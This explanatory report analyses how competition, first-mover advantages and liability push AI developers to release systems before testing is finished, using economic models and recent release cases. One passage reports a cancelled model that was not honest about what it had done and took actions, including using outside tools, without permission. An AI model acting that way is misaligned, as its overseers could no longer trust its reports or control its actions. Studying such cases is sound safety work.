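# How economic and social structures push AI deployment toward accidents and misuse

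## Accident, misuse and the conditions behind them

A structural cause of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a feature of a situation that makes risky choices likely no matter who is choosing, such as competition between firms or a rule about who pays for damage. This section concerns choices about deployment, which means putting an AI system into real use by releasing it to the public, selling it, or running it inside an organisation. Both developers (the companies that train AI models) and adopters (the companies, agencies and private individuals that use those models) make these choices. Hardly any of them want to hurt anyone. Research on structural causes tries to explain why developers still sometimes release systems before testing is finished, and why adopters sometimes remove safeguards (filters, refusals, human checks) that would have caught a failure or stopped a criminal.

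That research grew out of dissatisfaction with two older terms. Accident risk is the chance of harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting a cyclist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an influential technical definition of accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when their designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse risk is the chance of harm from a person using a system for a harmful purpose, as when a fraudster uses a voice generator to fake a relative's voice on the telephone.

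Most reported harms can be classified as either accident or misuse if someone insists on it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as neither. MIT's *incident overview*, which charts the same collection, labels about half the incidents intentional. Software assigned the labels in both cases, and volunteers submit the reports, so the shares reflect what people notice and send in more than how often each kind of harm occurs. The database also records the main cause of each incident as "AI" (699 incidents), "human" (281) or "other" (8), so a cause such as a release deadline or a price war could only be recorded as "other".

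### The last step in the chain

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that discussions of accidents and misuse tend to stop at the last step in a chain of causes: the person who misused the technology, or the system that did something unexpected. As a result, they argued, policymakers write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish the guilty, but leave the earlier causes in place.

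Their example is the railways of 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so helped to widen a war that many of them entered defensively.

From this Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew two questions. The first is how AI changes the structures in which people act. For example, better data collection and processing might let a state find its rival's hidden missiles, which would give the rival a reason to strike early in a crisis even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The second is how existing structures change people's decisions about AI. Their example is the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which engineers had switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake partly because they feared looking worse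 than competitors. From here on, this report covers the second question. It discusses the ways AI reshapes society, such as exposing hidden missiles or eliminating jobs, only where they affect decisions to deploy AI.

### Changing one agent

To tell a structural cause from an ordinary personal failing, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one agent had behaved differently. Advice about misuse usually focuses on a malicious person's motives or access, and advice about accidents on an engineer's patience, competence or caution. People who give either kind of advice assume that a change in this one agent would substantially reduce the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that in many situations it would barely change the risk. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

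Suppose six companies sell software that handles bank transfers, and each has cut its testing from eight weeks to two because the others have. If a conscientious manager at one of them restores the eight weeks, her product comes out late, most of her customers sign with the other five, and the public ends up with about as much badly tested software as before. If instead only one company skipped its tests, out of sloppiness, while the others tested properly, replacing its manager would remove most of the risk.

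The test is easy to misapply, because almost every disaster had somebody who could have stopped it. A single alert programmer might have caught the bank-transfer bug that emptied a pensioner's account. A structural explanation can still hold, because it concerns how often such bugs get through across all the firms working under the same pressure. A later version of the test blurs this distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, covers AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. It defines structural risks as harms that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Read strictly, this definition excludes the bank-transfer bug, since one programmer could have prevented it, and most of the other cases that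 made the idea worth having. The 2019 version is more useful. It also allows for degrees, since a careful manager makes a real difference with half the market but very little with a sixtieth of it.

### Four terms from economics

The manager who restores the testing ends up worse off, for reasons that economists have terms for. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies these concepts to AI companies. All three were at OpenAI at the time.

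An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. One example comes from a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. Such a fault endangers drivers, who may pay less for the car or buy another make if they hear about faults like this. It also endangers pedestrians, but they take no part in the sale, so the risk to them doesn't affect the price. Unless a court or regulator makes the manufacturer pay for that risk, the manufacturer has too little reason to reduce it.

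A first-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm keeps because it released first. For example, if the first gym in a small town signs people up for a year in January, a better gym that opens in June finds most of them under contract until the next January. For AI companies, Askell and colleagues list switching costs for customers, patents and secrecy, and early control of scarce hardware, data and researchers as possible sources of this advantage. They acknowledge that the advantage may not exist. A latecomer can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until regulations are clear, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. If being first brings little benefit, firms gain little by rushing, so Askell and colleagues present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast.

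A race to the bottom is an outcome in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do or may, though all would prefer that none did. For example, when haulage companies bid for the same contracts, one may keep its drivers at the wheel for fourteen hours and quote a lower price. The others follow to keep their customers, and soon every company has exhausted drivers and about as much business as before. A common rule is a limit or duty that binds all competitors at once, such as a legal cap on driving hours. A company that could not afford to adopt the cap alone may welcome it as a law, because its rivals have to follow it too.

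These definitions don't make the bad outcome inevitable. Buyers often prefer safe products, courts award damages, and a firm that expects to be in business for decades has a reputation to protect. Askell and colleagues accept all this but argue that such incentives are probably weaker for AI than for most products, in part because few customers can judge how safe a complex model is. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they call implausible but adopt as a worst case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is similarly cautious. It argues that competitors who each act reasonably can together produce a less safe result, but that liability, coordination and the rewards of reliability can change that. It adds that anyone who claims this effect is present has to show it in the specific setting.

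### A third box, or a cause of what is in the other two?

In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse, but within months Askell and colleagues were using "structural risks" to mean a separate class of harms. These harms, including joblessness and military conflict, fit neither accident nor misuse as narrowly defined. Other writers later asked what share of the total danger was structural.

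In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues against dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He was writing about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but his argument also applies to smaller harms. Without regulation, he expects negligent and reckless deployment by people who disregard the harm to others. He says that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better and in some cases did. Calling it misuse implies that they set out to do evil, when most of them were only somewhat selfish and willing to trade a little of everyone's safety for a large personal gain. Neither category therefore covers foreseeable harm from negligence. He later clarified that he objects less to either word than to treating them as the only two options.

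Rohin Shah, who went on to lead the DeepMind paper, replied in a comment that the terms have the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded the point about rhetoric but worried that the language of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less so. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the thread, agreed with Shah about the word, noting that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. But he abandoned the dichotomy between accident and misuse. If two countries each use AI to win a war and everybody dies in the crossfire, he wrote, he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse, and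 the systems did only what their designers wanted.

Shah and Byrnes seem to be right that an "accident", in ordinary English, can be someone's fault, and the definition given above leaves the question of blame open. Krueger is right about the gap between accident and misuse. As a commenter pointed out under another forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the law has long had names for what lies in that gap. The legal categories range from intent, through oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (the person knows there is a chance of harm) and negligence (the person should have known), to pure accident, which nobody could have expected. A company that ships an undertested product because its rival ships next week is usually somewhere in the middle of that range, partly because of the rival.

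The post, co-written with Jess Whittlestone, offers what looks like the best way to resolve the dispute. It treats structure as a way of examining any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger is structural, though one can ask how much of a given risk would go away if the incentives changed. Its examples deliberately overlap with the older categories of accident and misuse. Researchers under pressure to publish may spread language models that other people then use for mass misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. In a later comment, the author wrote that when things go wrong, the reason can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. The author found sorting cases by which is "mostly" to blame more confusing than helpful.

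An accident, as defined here, requires only that AI systems act in ways nobody intended, even if everyone involved is competent. This covers the post's example of capable, well-meaning companies that hand more and more control to AI systems, because those that hold back lose ground, until people are no longer in control. The example might seem to be a third kind of harm, since nobody in it is malicious or incompetent. The cases that are neither accidents nor misuse are those like the hidden missiles, where AI works as planned and the damage happens elsewhere. They belong to the question of how AI affects structures.

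Published classifications differ in how they treat the conditions behind accidents and misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discuss labour markets and human autonomy under the last. Shah and colleagues list structural risks as one of four areas, which they say are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, but they discuss competitive pressure under "mistakes", as a reason armed forces might deploy AI despite the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists races between developers under "risk amplifiers". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares several such schemes and calls the sorting "fairly subjective".

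In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them the others' answers in each round. On average, the experts rated "competitive dynamics" as severe as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts specialized in AI risk, but some had nominated themselves and they were not forecasters with a track record, so the figure is a measure of concern. Competition would cause such a catastrophe indirectly. The definition the experts used describes it as raising the chance that developers release unsafe and error-prone systems. The deaths would then come from a weapon, a cyberattack or a malfunction, which the experts rated separately, so adding the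 estimates together would count some of the same disasters twice.

Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss but have not yet done so. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. Ice on a road is a hazard. It makes collisions more frequent, including some that careless drivers cause, but collisions on ice are not a third category alongside careless and deliberate ones. Competition, liability rules and investors' demands are likewise contributing causes that raise or lower the odds of AI accidents and misuse.

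Past disasters only partly show how much economic and social structures contribute to AI accidents and misuse. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find common organisational mechanisms behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI developers now face the same ones. This makes the mechanisms credible, but the three cases were picked because they ended badly, so they cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressures without causing harm. Estimating the contribution of these pressures requires cases, models or experiments in which they vary, to test whether decisions vary with them.

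## Why competing firms release before testing is finished

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study a single decision, whether to release an AI product now or test it first. In a model, unlike in a real company, economists can change one pressure and hold everything else fixed. The firms in this model know the odds, care only about profit and never miscalculate, so if they still release too early, the cause is structural.

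### One firm with no rival

The model has two periods, such as this year and next year. The firm's product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale. An unsafe product causes serious harm in the first period it is on sale, and the firm has to pay L, which may be far less than the public loses.

If there were only one period and no chance to test, the firm would expect to earn (1 − λ) − λL. This is positive when λ is below 1/(1 + L). A firm that would lose four times as much from a failure as it would earn from a success (L = 4) therefore releases if the chance of failure is under 20 percent.

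With two periods, the firm can spend the first one testing. Testing catches an unsafe product with probability β and never raises a false alarm, so a bad result is conclusive but a clean one only improves the odds. A firm that releases immediately finds out for certain whether its product is safe. If it is, the firm keeps selling it, and if not, the firm withdraws it and pays nothing further. With δ as the weight the firm puts on the second period, the two options are worth:

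- Release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL
- Test first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

Subtracting the second from the first shows that early release pays more when λ is below 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L). With perfect testing (β = 1), this threshold is 20 percent, as before. If testing catches three-quarters of unsafe products and the two periods count equally (δ = 1), it rises to 25 percent.

Worse testing makes early release more attractive. If a product has a 22 percent chance of being unsafe, releasing it now loses 0.10 on average in the first period, since 0.78 − 0.22 × 4 = −0.10. But customers' use then exposes every unsafe product, while a firm that tests first still releases a quarter of them. Over both periods, releasing now is worth 0.68 and testing first is worth 0.56.

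Between 25 and 50 percent, this firm tests first and releases only after a clean result, and above 50 percent it never releases. These thresholds apply when testing is reasonably good (β above δ/(1 + δ), which is one half when the periods count equally). A firm with worse tests skips them and either releases at once or drops the product.

Firms would therefore sometimes release early even without competition. The effect of a rival is easier to see if we first assume perfect testing, because a firm could then learn in private everything it would learn from an early release.

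### Adding a rival

Now two identical firms face the same choice. Their risks may be related, because many AI products are adapted from the same few underlying models and can inherit the same faults. The correlation ρ measures how closely the risks are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe). Firms that enter the market together split it equally. If one firm enters early and its product turns out to be safe, it has a first-mover advantage and keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other arrives.

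This example uses the formulas of Choi and colleagues with invented numbers. It assumes perfect testing, L = 4, δ = 1, λ = 0.22 and ρ = 0.5. The chance that both products are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), or 0.694. The chance that only the first firm's product is safe is 0.086, and the chance that only the second firm's is safe is the same. The chance that neither is safe is 0.134.

If both firms wait, each gets half the market when both products are safe and the whole market when only its own is, for an expected payoff of 0.347 + 0.086 = 0.433. If both rush, neither gains a head start, so they share the second period in the same way. But they also split an early market that loses 0.10 on average, which reduces each firm's expected payoff to 0.383.

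A firm that rushes alone bears the whole early loss and then keeps the share k if the rival's product is also safe. Its expected profit is −0.10 + 0.694k + 0.086. The firm that waited gets 0.694(1 − k) + 0.086. This table gives one firm's expected profit for three values of k:

| Share the first mover keeps | Both wait | Both rush | Rush alone | Wait while the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
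| k = 0.8 | 0.433 | 0.383 | 0.541 | 0.225 |
| k = 0.6 | 0.433 | 0.383 | 0.402 | 0.363 |
| k = 0.55 | 0.433 | 0.383 | 0.368 | 0.398 |

With k = 0.8, a firm does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Rushing brings it 0.541 instead of 0.433 if the rival waits, and 0.383 instead of 0.225 if the rival also rushes. Both firms therefore rush, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if both had waited, which makes this a race to the bottom in the strict sense. The public is also worse off, because when both firms rush there is a 31 percent chance that at least one unsafe product is on sale. If both had waited, perfect testing would have kept every unsafe product off the market.

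With k = 0.55, waiting is better whatever the rival does, and nobody rushes.

### Fear of missing out

Choi and colleagues describe the middle case, k = 0.6, as driven by fear of missing out. A firm that expects its rival to wait should also wait, since waiting brings 0.433 and rushing alone brings 0.402. A firm that expects its rival to rush should rush, since rushing brings 0.383 and waiting brings 0.363. It is therefore stable for both firms to wait or for both to rush, and which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

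The fear is reasonable in this case. With k = 0.6, a head start is worth 0.694 × (0.6 − 0.5), or about 0.07. Rushing alone costs a firm 0.10, so it does better to wait if its rival waits. But if the rival rushes too, the two firms split the early market and the early losses, so rushing costs each only 0.05 and is worth doing. With these numbers, both firms wait when k is below about 0.57 and both rush when it is above about 0.64. In between, they may both wait or both rush.

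In the middle range, a credible assurance that the rival will wait is enough to stop the race, because a firm that expects its rival to wait has no reason to release early. With k = 0.8, an assurance would not stop it, because a firm that trusts its rival to wait gains the most by breaking its own promise. Stopping the race would then require a common rule or some other way to make the promise binding. Firms may find it hard to give even an assurance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter American AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. A regulator might treat two competitors as a cartel if they agree on when to launch.

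Firms are also more likely to race when their products are similar. A head start helps a firm only if its rival survives to compete for the market, and when the products' risks are more closely linked, a firm with a safe product more often faces a rival that also has one. At k = 0.65 with unrelated risks, the head start is worth 0.091, and a firm does better to wait if its rival waits. If ρ rises to 0.5, the head start is worth 0.104, and rushing is better whatever the rival does.

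Better testing can create a race to the bottom. Suppose testing caught only three-quarters of unsafe products, with everything else as before. Both firms would then expect 0.383 from rushing and only 0.262 from waiting, because some faulty products would pass the tests and cost them money later. The firms would agree to rush, so by the definition that Choi and colleagues use, this is no longer a race to the bottom, although the public still gets untested products. Perfect tests would make waiting the better joint choice, but when k is large, it would still not be the better choice for either firm individually. In most of the cases they examine, Choi and colleagues find that the race is most likely when testing is neither very poor nor nearly perfect.

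### Where a head start comes from

The whole argument so far depends on k, which the paper does not estimate from data. Instead, it gives reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI. The most important are user data, AI-assisted research and switching costs, though the evidence for them is uneven.

A product with more users collects more questions, corrections and ratings, which its developer can use to improve the next version and attract still more users. Choi and colleagues cite reports in which competition authorities found this data especially useful for rare requests, which developers have trouble anticipating. But in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) say that such data is not the main source of quality improvements. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that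 is behind if each additional batch of data is much less useful than the one before. The International Center for Law & Economics says that few economic studies have examined these data effects and that the theory has little empirical support.

The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* goes further and argues that access to data does not currently keep newcomers out, because developers can get training data from open or commercial sources. This argument is convincing for the text needed to build a model, but less so for a firm's records of what its customers asked for and rejected, which nobody else can buy. The advantage from user data is probably small for a general chatbot and larger for a specialised product, such as one that drafts insurance claims, because developers can learn what works only from its use.

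The second source is AI that helps to build the next AI. Korinek and Vipra describe a loop in which the company with the best model does its research faster, builds a better model and pulls further ahead. In 2024 Google reported that AI was already producing more than a quarter of its new code. This could become the largest advantage of all, but a company can gain it by using its model internally, without selling it. The loop is therefore a weak reason to rush a public release, except that sales help to pay for the research, but a strong reason to put an untested model to work inside the company, which is also deployment.

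Switching costs are easier to observe. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, lists what customers have to leave behind or rebuild when they change supplier: past conversations, access permissions, connections to other software, and stores of prompts written for one model's habits. He takes the prices customers pay as a sign that these switching costs matter. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many models, closed models handled about 80 percent of the traffic between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text) on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well.

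Customers then switched developers faster than one would have predicted from those figures. Taboga estimates that the closed models of the four leading American developers had 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and 23 percent in July, although their traffic grew in absolute terms. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its data understate how attached other customers are, but they show how small lock-in can be without technical obstacles.

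Other evidence is mixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models on OpenRouter gain users rapidly and level off within weeks, and that many apps use several models at once. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 percent of 170 active users of chat assistants used at least two, and more than half used three or more. But the sample was unusually keen on technology, and ChatGPT, which came first, still had the most users. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, describes a "glass slipper" effect, in which users who find an early model that fits their needs tend to stay with it. A firm that is first to do a particular job well may therefore keep the customers who need it, even while most of the market is still trying other models.

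A lead in technology is also different from a lead in customers. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 AI developers that had surpassed the original GPT-4 little more than a year after it had almost no rivals. Its maker, OpenAI, still had a significant lead in users and revenue, which they attribute to OpenAI being first. The model's k refers to customers, so rivals catching up quickly on test scores does not show that k is low.

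Some of the advantage may be desirable. In the model, a product still on sale in the second period has proved safe, while a newcomer's product usually has not. Choi and colleagues point out that part of the larger market share can be seen as a premium for this safety record. But a firm that hopes to earn the premium still has a reason to release early.

Nobody can tell from this whether k for a given product is closer to 0.55 or 0.8. It is probably low for developers who buy API access and can switch suppliers by changing a line of code, and higher for companies that have built their daily work around one supplier's software. Executives also have to guess, and a firm that believes lost customers never return will rush its release even if those customers would have come back in a month.

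### Two releases by OpenAI

In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Fortune (2025) reports that he called it a critical time for ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* (Keegan) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was rushing to release an updated model, GPT-5.2. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a later release date to improve the model. OpenAI released it in December.

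This appears to fit the model's prediction, but OpenAI disputes the cause. Fortune (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, as saying that the code red helped with the release but was not why it came that week, and that OpenAI had been working on the model for many months. The reports also don't say that the employees wanted the extra time for safety tests. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a rival's launch cut testing short, though it is decent evidence that the launch changed OpenAI's priorities.

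Companies often release models soon after a competitor does, but they can do this without cutting testing short. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after another company took first place on a popular leaderboard. In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and overtook it. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers hold finished models in reserve until a competitor releases one, though no public evidence confirms this. A model held in reserve could already have passed all its tests. It is therefore hard to judge from a release date whether testing was finished without also knowing when it began and what the company had planned to check.

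In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

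OpenAI waited for the test and acted on the result in one of the most competitive markets in the world, so competition doesn't always force an early release. The case doesn't show which of the model's numbers explains the decision. OpenAI may have judged that customers would still be there a few weeks later, or that a failure would be very expensive. Beaumont also reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure to answer for the abuse of its models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but objects that such a decision should not be up to a private firm. The model partly supports his worry, since a firm that waits because k is low may stop waiting when k rises.

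### Waiting for a rival to run the experiment

Firms can also delay release for longer than they would jointly like. If two products share the same weaknesses, both firms learn from the first release whether their products are safe, and the firm that waited learns this without having to release its own product first.

Suppose the risks are perfectly linked (ρ = 1), testing catches three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps only 55 percent of the market. With λ = 0.22 and L = 4 as before, one firm releases and the other waits. The first firm expects a payoff of 0.329 and the second expects 0.351. Each would prefer the other to go first, but going first is still much better than both waiting, which would bring each firm 0.198.

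If the chance of an unsafe product rises to 28 percent, a firm whose rival waits expects a slight loss from releasing (−0.004) and a gain of 0.115 from waiting. If its rival releases, it expects 0.324 from waiting and 0.160 from releasing too. Both firms therefore wait, although each would expect more (0.160) if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It occurs when the first mover's advantage is small and a firm learns much less from testing than it would from a rival's launch.

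They also find that a firm may hold back even when its risks are unrelated to its rival's, in the hope that the rival's product will fail and leave it the whole market.

"Insufficient" here means less early release than would maximize the firms' combined profit. But when the damage from a failure is large and the two periods count about equally, the paper finds that society does best if neither firm releases in the first period. In that case the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public, even though they are only waiting for someone else to take the risk. The drawback is that if the product would have been safe and useful, everybody gets it later.

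Free-riding also explains why the fear of missing out is weaker in some markets. A firm that can learn a lot from its rival's launch has a reason to wait and watch. But if its own tests teach it more than the rival's launch would, waiting has little value, and the launch increases the pressure on the firm to release too.

### How far the model can be trusted

The conclusions depend on several simplifications. The model has only two firms and two periods, so a firm cannot regret a rushed release and behave differently in many later ones. Other models allow for many firms and for a disaster that ruins all of them. Each firm's λ is fixed, so it can choose when to release but cannot spend money to make the product safer. It also cannot release to a small group of customers before everyone else. Choi and colleagues relax one assumption, that competition does not affect prices. In the case they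 examine where a race can occur, a small amount of price competition widens the range of conditions in which each firm rushes although both would prefer to wait.

Their most general results allow for imperfect testing and partly linked risks. To keep the algebra manageable, they set L equal to the profit from a safe product and study only products that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. Few companies would sell a product at those odds. Under these assumptions, a race is possible only if the first mover keeps a large share, at least 75 percent when λ is 0.6, and nobody releases early when λ is above about 0.73. The cases of perfect testing and of perfectly linked risks allow more realistic numbers, so the examples above use them.

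A less visible assumption is that harm shrinks with market share. A firm with half the customers pays half the damages, so a firm that rushes expects to pay less if its rival rushes too. This is reasonable for a fault that hurts customers one at a time, but wrong for a model that helps a single buyer make a weapon, because that damage does not depend on how many other customers the firm has. If each firm had to pay the full L in the example with k = 0.8, a firm would still rush if its rival waited but not if its rival rushed, so one firm would release early instead of two.

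The model also assumes that an unsafe product is discovered within one period and that its maker can then withdraw it. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. This complicates Choi and colleagues' proposal to reduce first-mover advantages through public support for open-weight models. Such models do seem to weaken the leaders' hold on customers, as the OpenRouter figures suggest, but the harm from an unsafe one would continue into the second period and beyond. For the single firm described at the start, with its 22 percent risk and imperfect tests, that continued harm would turn an expected gain of 0.68 from early release into an expected loss of 0.20. The firm would then test first, but only if it still had to pay for harm done by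 copies it no longer controlled.

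## How rivals' number and behaviour change the risk a firm accepts

In the release model of Choi and colleagues, an unsafe product costs its own maker money. In other models, a disaster ruins every competitor, whoever causes it. A firm that cuts safety in these models endangers itself, which should restrain it, but even a careful firm is exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

The formal argument began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the chance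 of disaster is 1 − μ/n, where μ is the highest capability a team can have. With μ = 1, this is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Extra teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability affects the race much more than skimping on safety does, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

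### A race that every firm expects to lose from

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of competitors affects risk. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

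When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a firm that leaves the race still suffers any disaster, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI first is worth 10 to a firm if no disaster follows, that a disaster is worth −20 to every firm, and that whoever builds AGI first has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If a rival wins, the firm gains nothing but still faces the same risk of disaster, which is worth −8. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with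 a different kind of model, which treats AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. A rule that bound them all would relieve the pressure on each of them. But an established company might also ask for regulation because it hopes the rules will keep newcomers out, so such requests are poor evidence for the model.

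Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of competitors. With only a few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A government that restricted computing power in such a market could therefore increase the risk. To avoid this, it would have to know whether the market had more or fewer competitors than the critical number.

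### Two rivals may be worse than ten

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a very different conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the least restricted version determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. The outcome is safest with a single developer and least safe with two. Adding rivals beyond two makes it safer again, as long as players value winning less than they fear the catastrophe.

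A small relaxation of safety standards is less likely to decide a contest with many players. When all players start level, it raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The added risk of catastrophe is the same in each case.

In Polborn's model, a player that keeps tighter restrictions than its rivals loses ground without making anybody safer, so all players end up equally reckless. The player who most wants to win determines how reckless they all are. If even a slight advantage nearly decides the contest, everyone drops all restrictions, however many players there are.

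The two papers differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about the danger. If the danger depends on the single worst system, as Polborn assumes, an extra competitor adds little by joining. If every system adds its own danger, or if a new entrant leaves each firm with fewer resources for safety, more competitors increase the danger. A weapon recipe leaked by one model fits Polborn's assumption fairly well, while ordinary malfunctions at many companies add up. The effect of another AI company on total risk therefore probably depends on the kind of harm.

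### Two sources of haste

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why competing labs go too fast. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, so in the main scenario each month of delay reduces the danger.

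A lab that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent of what it stands to gain, and it improves its odds of becoming the industry's commercial leader, which is worth another 2.5 percent. But its haste also makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe would destroy the prospects of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Because of this externality, a lab accepts three times as much danger as it would if it counted all three losses.

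Gan expresses the result as a hurdle, the reduction in hazard (roughly, the accumulated chance of catastrophe) needed for a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab, the hurdle is 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. If a common rule sets one pace for all labs, the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, because some lab wins the prize whatever the pace and the labs take the whole loss into account.

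With these hurdles, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best it can do is 47 percent. Gan also calculated what happens when only one of the two forces is present:

| Forces present | Hurdle for a month's delay (%) | Computing power spent on capability (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
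|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and externality | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Prize only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Externality only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

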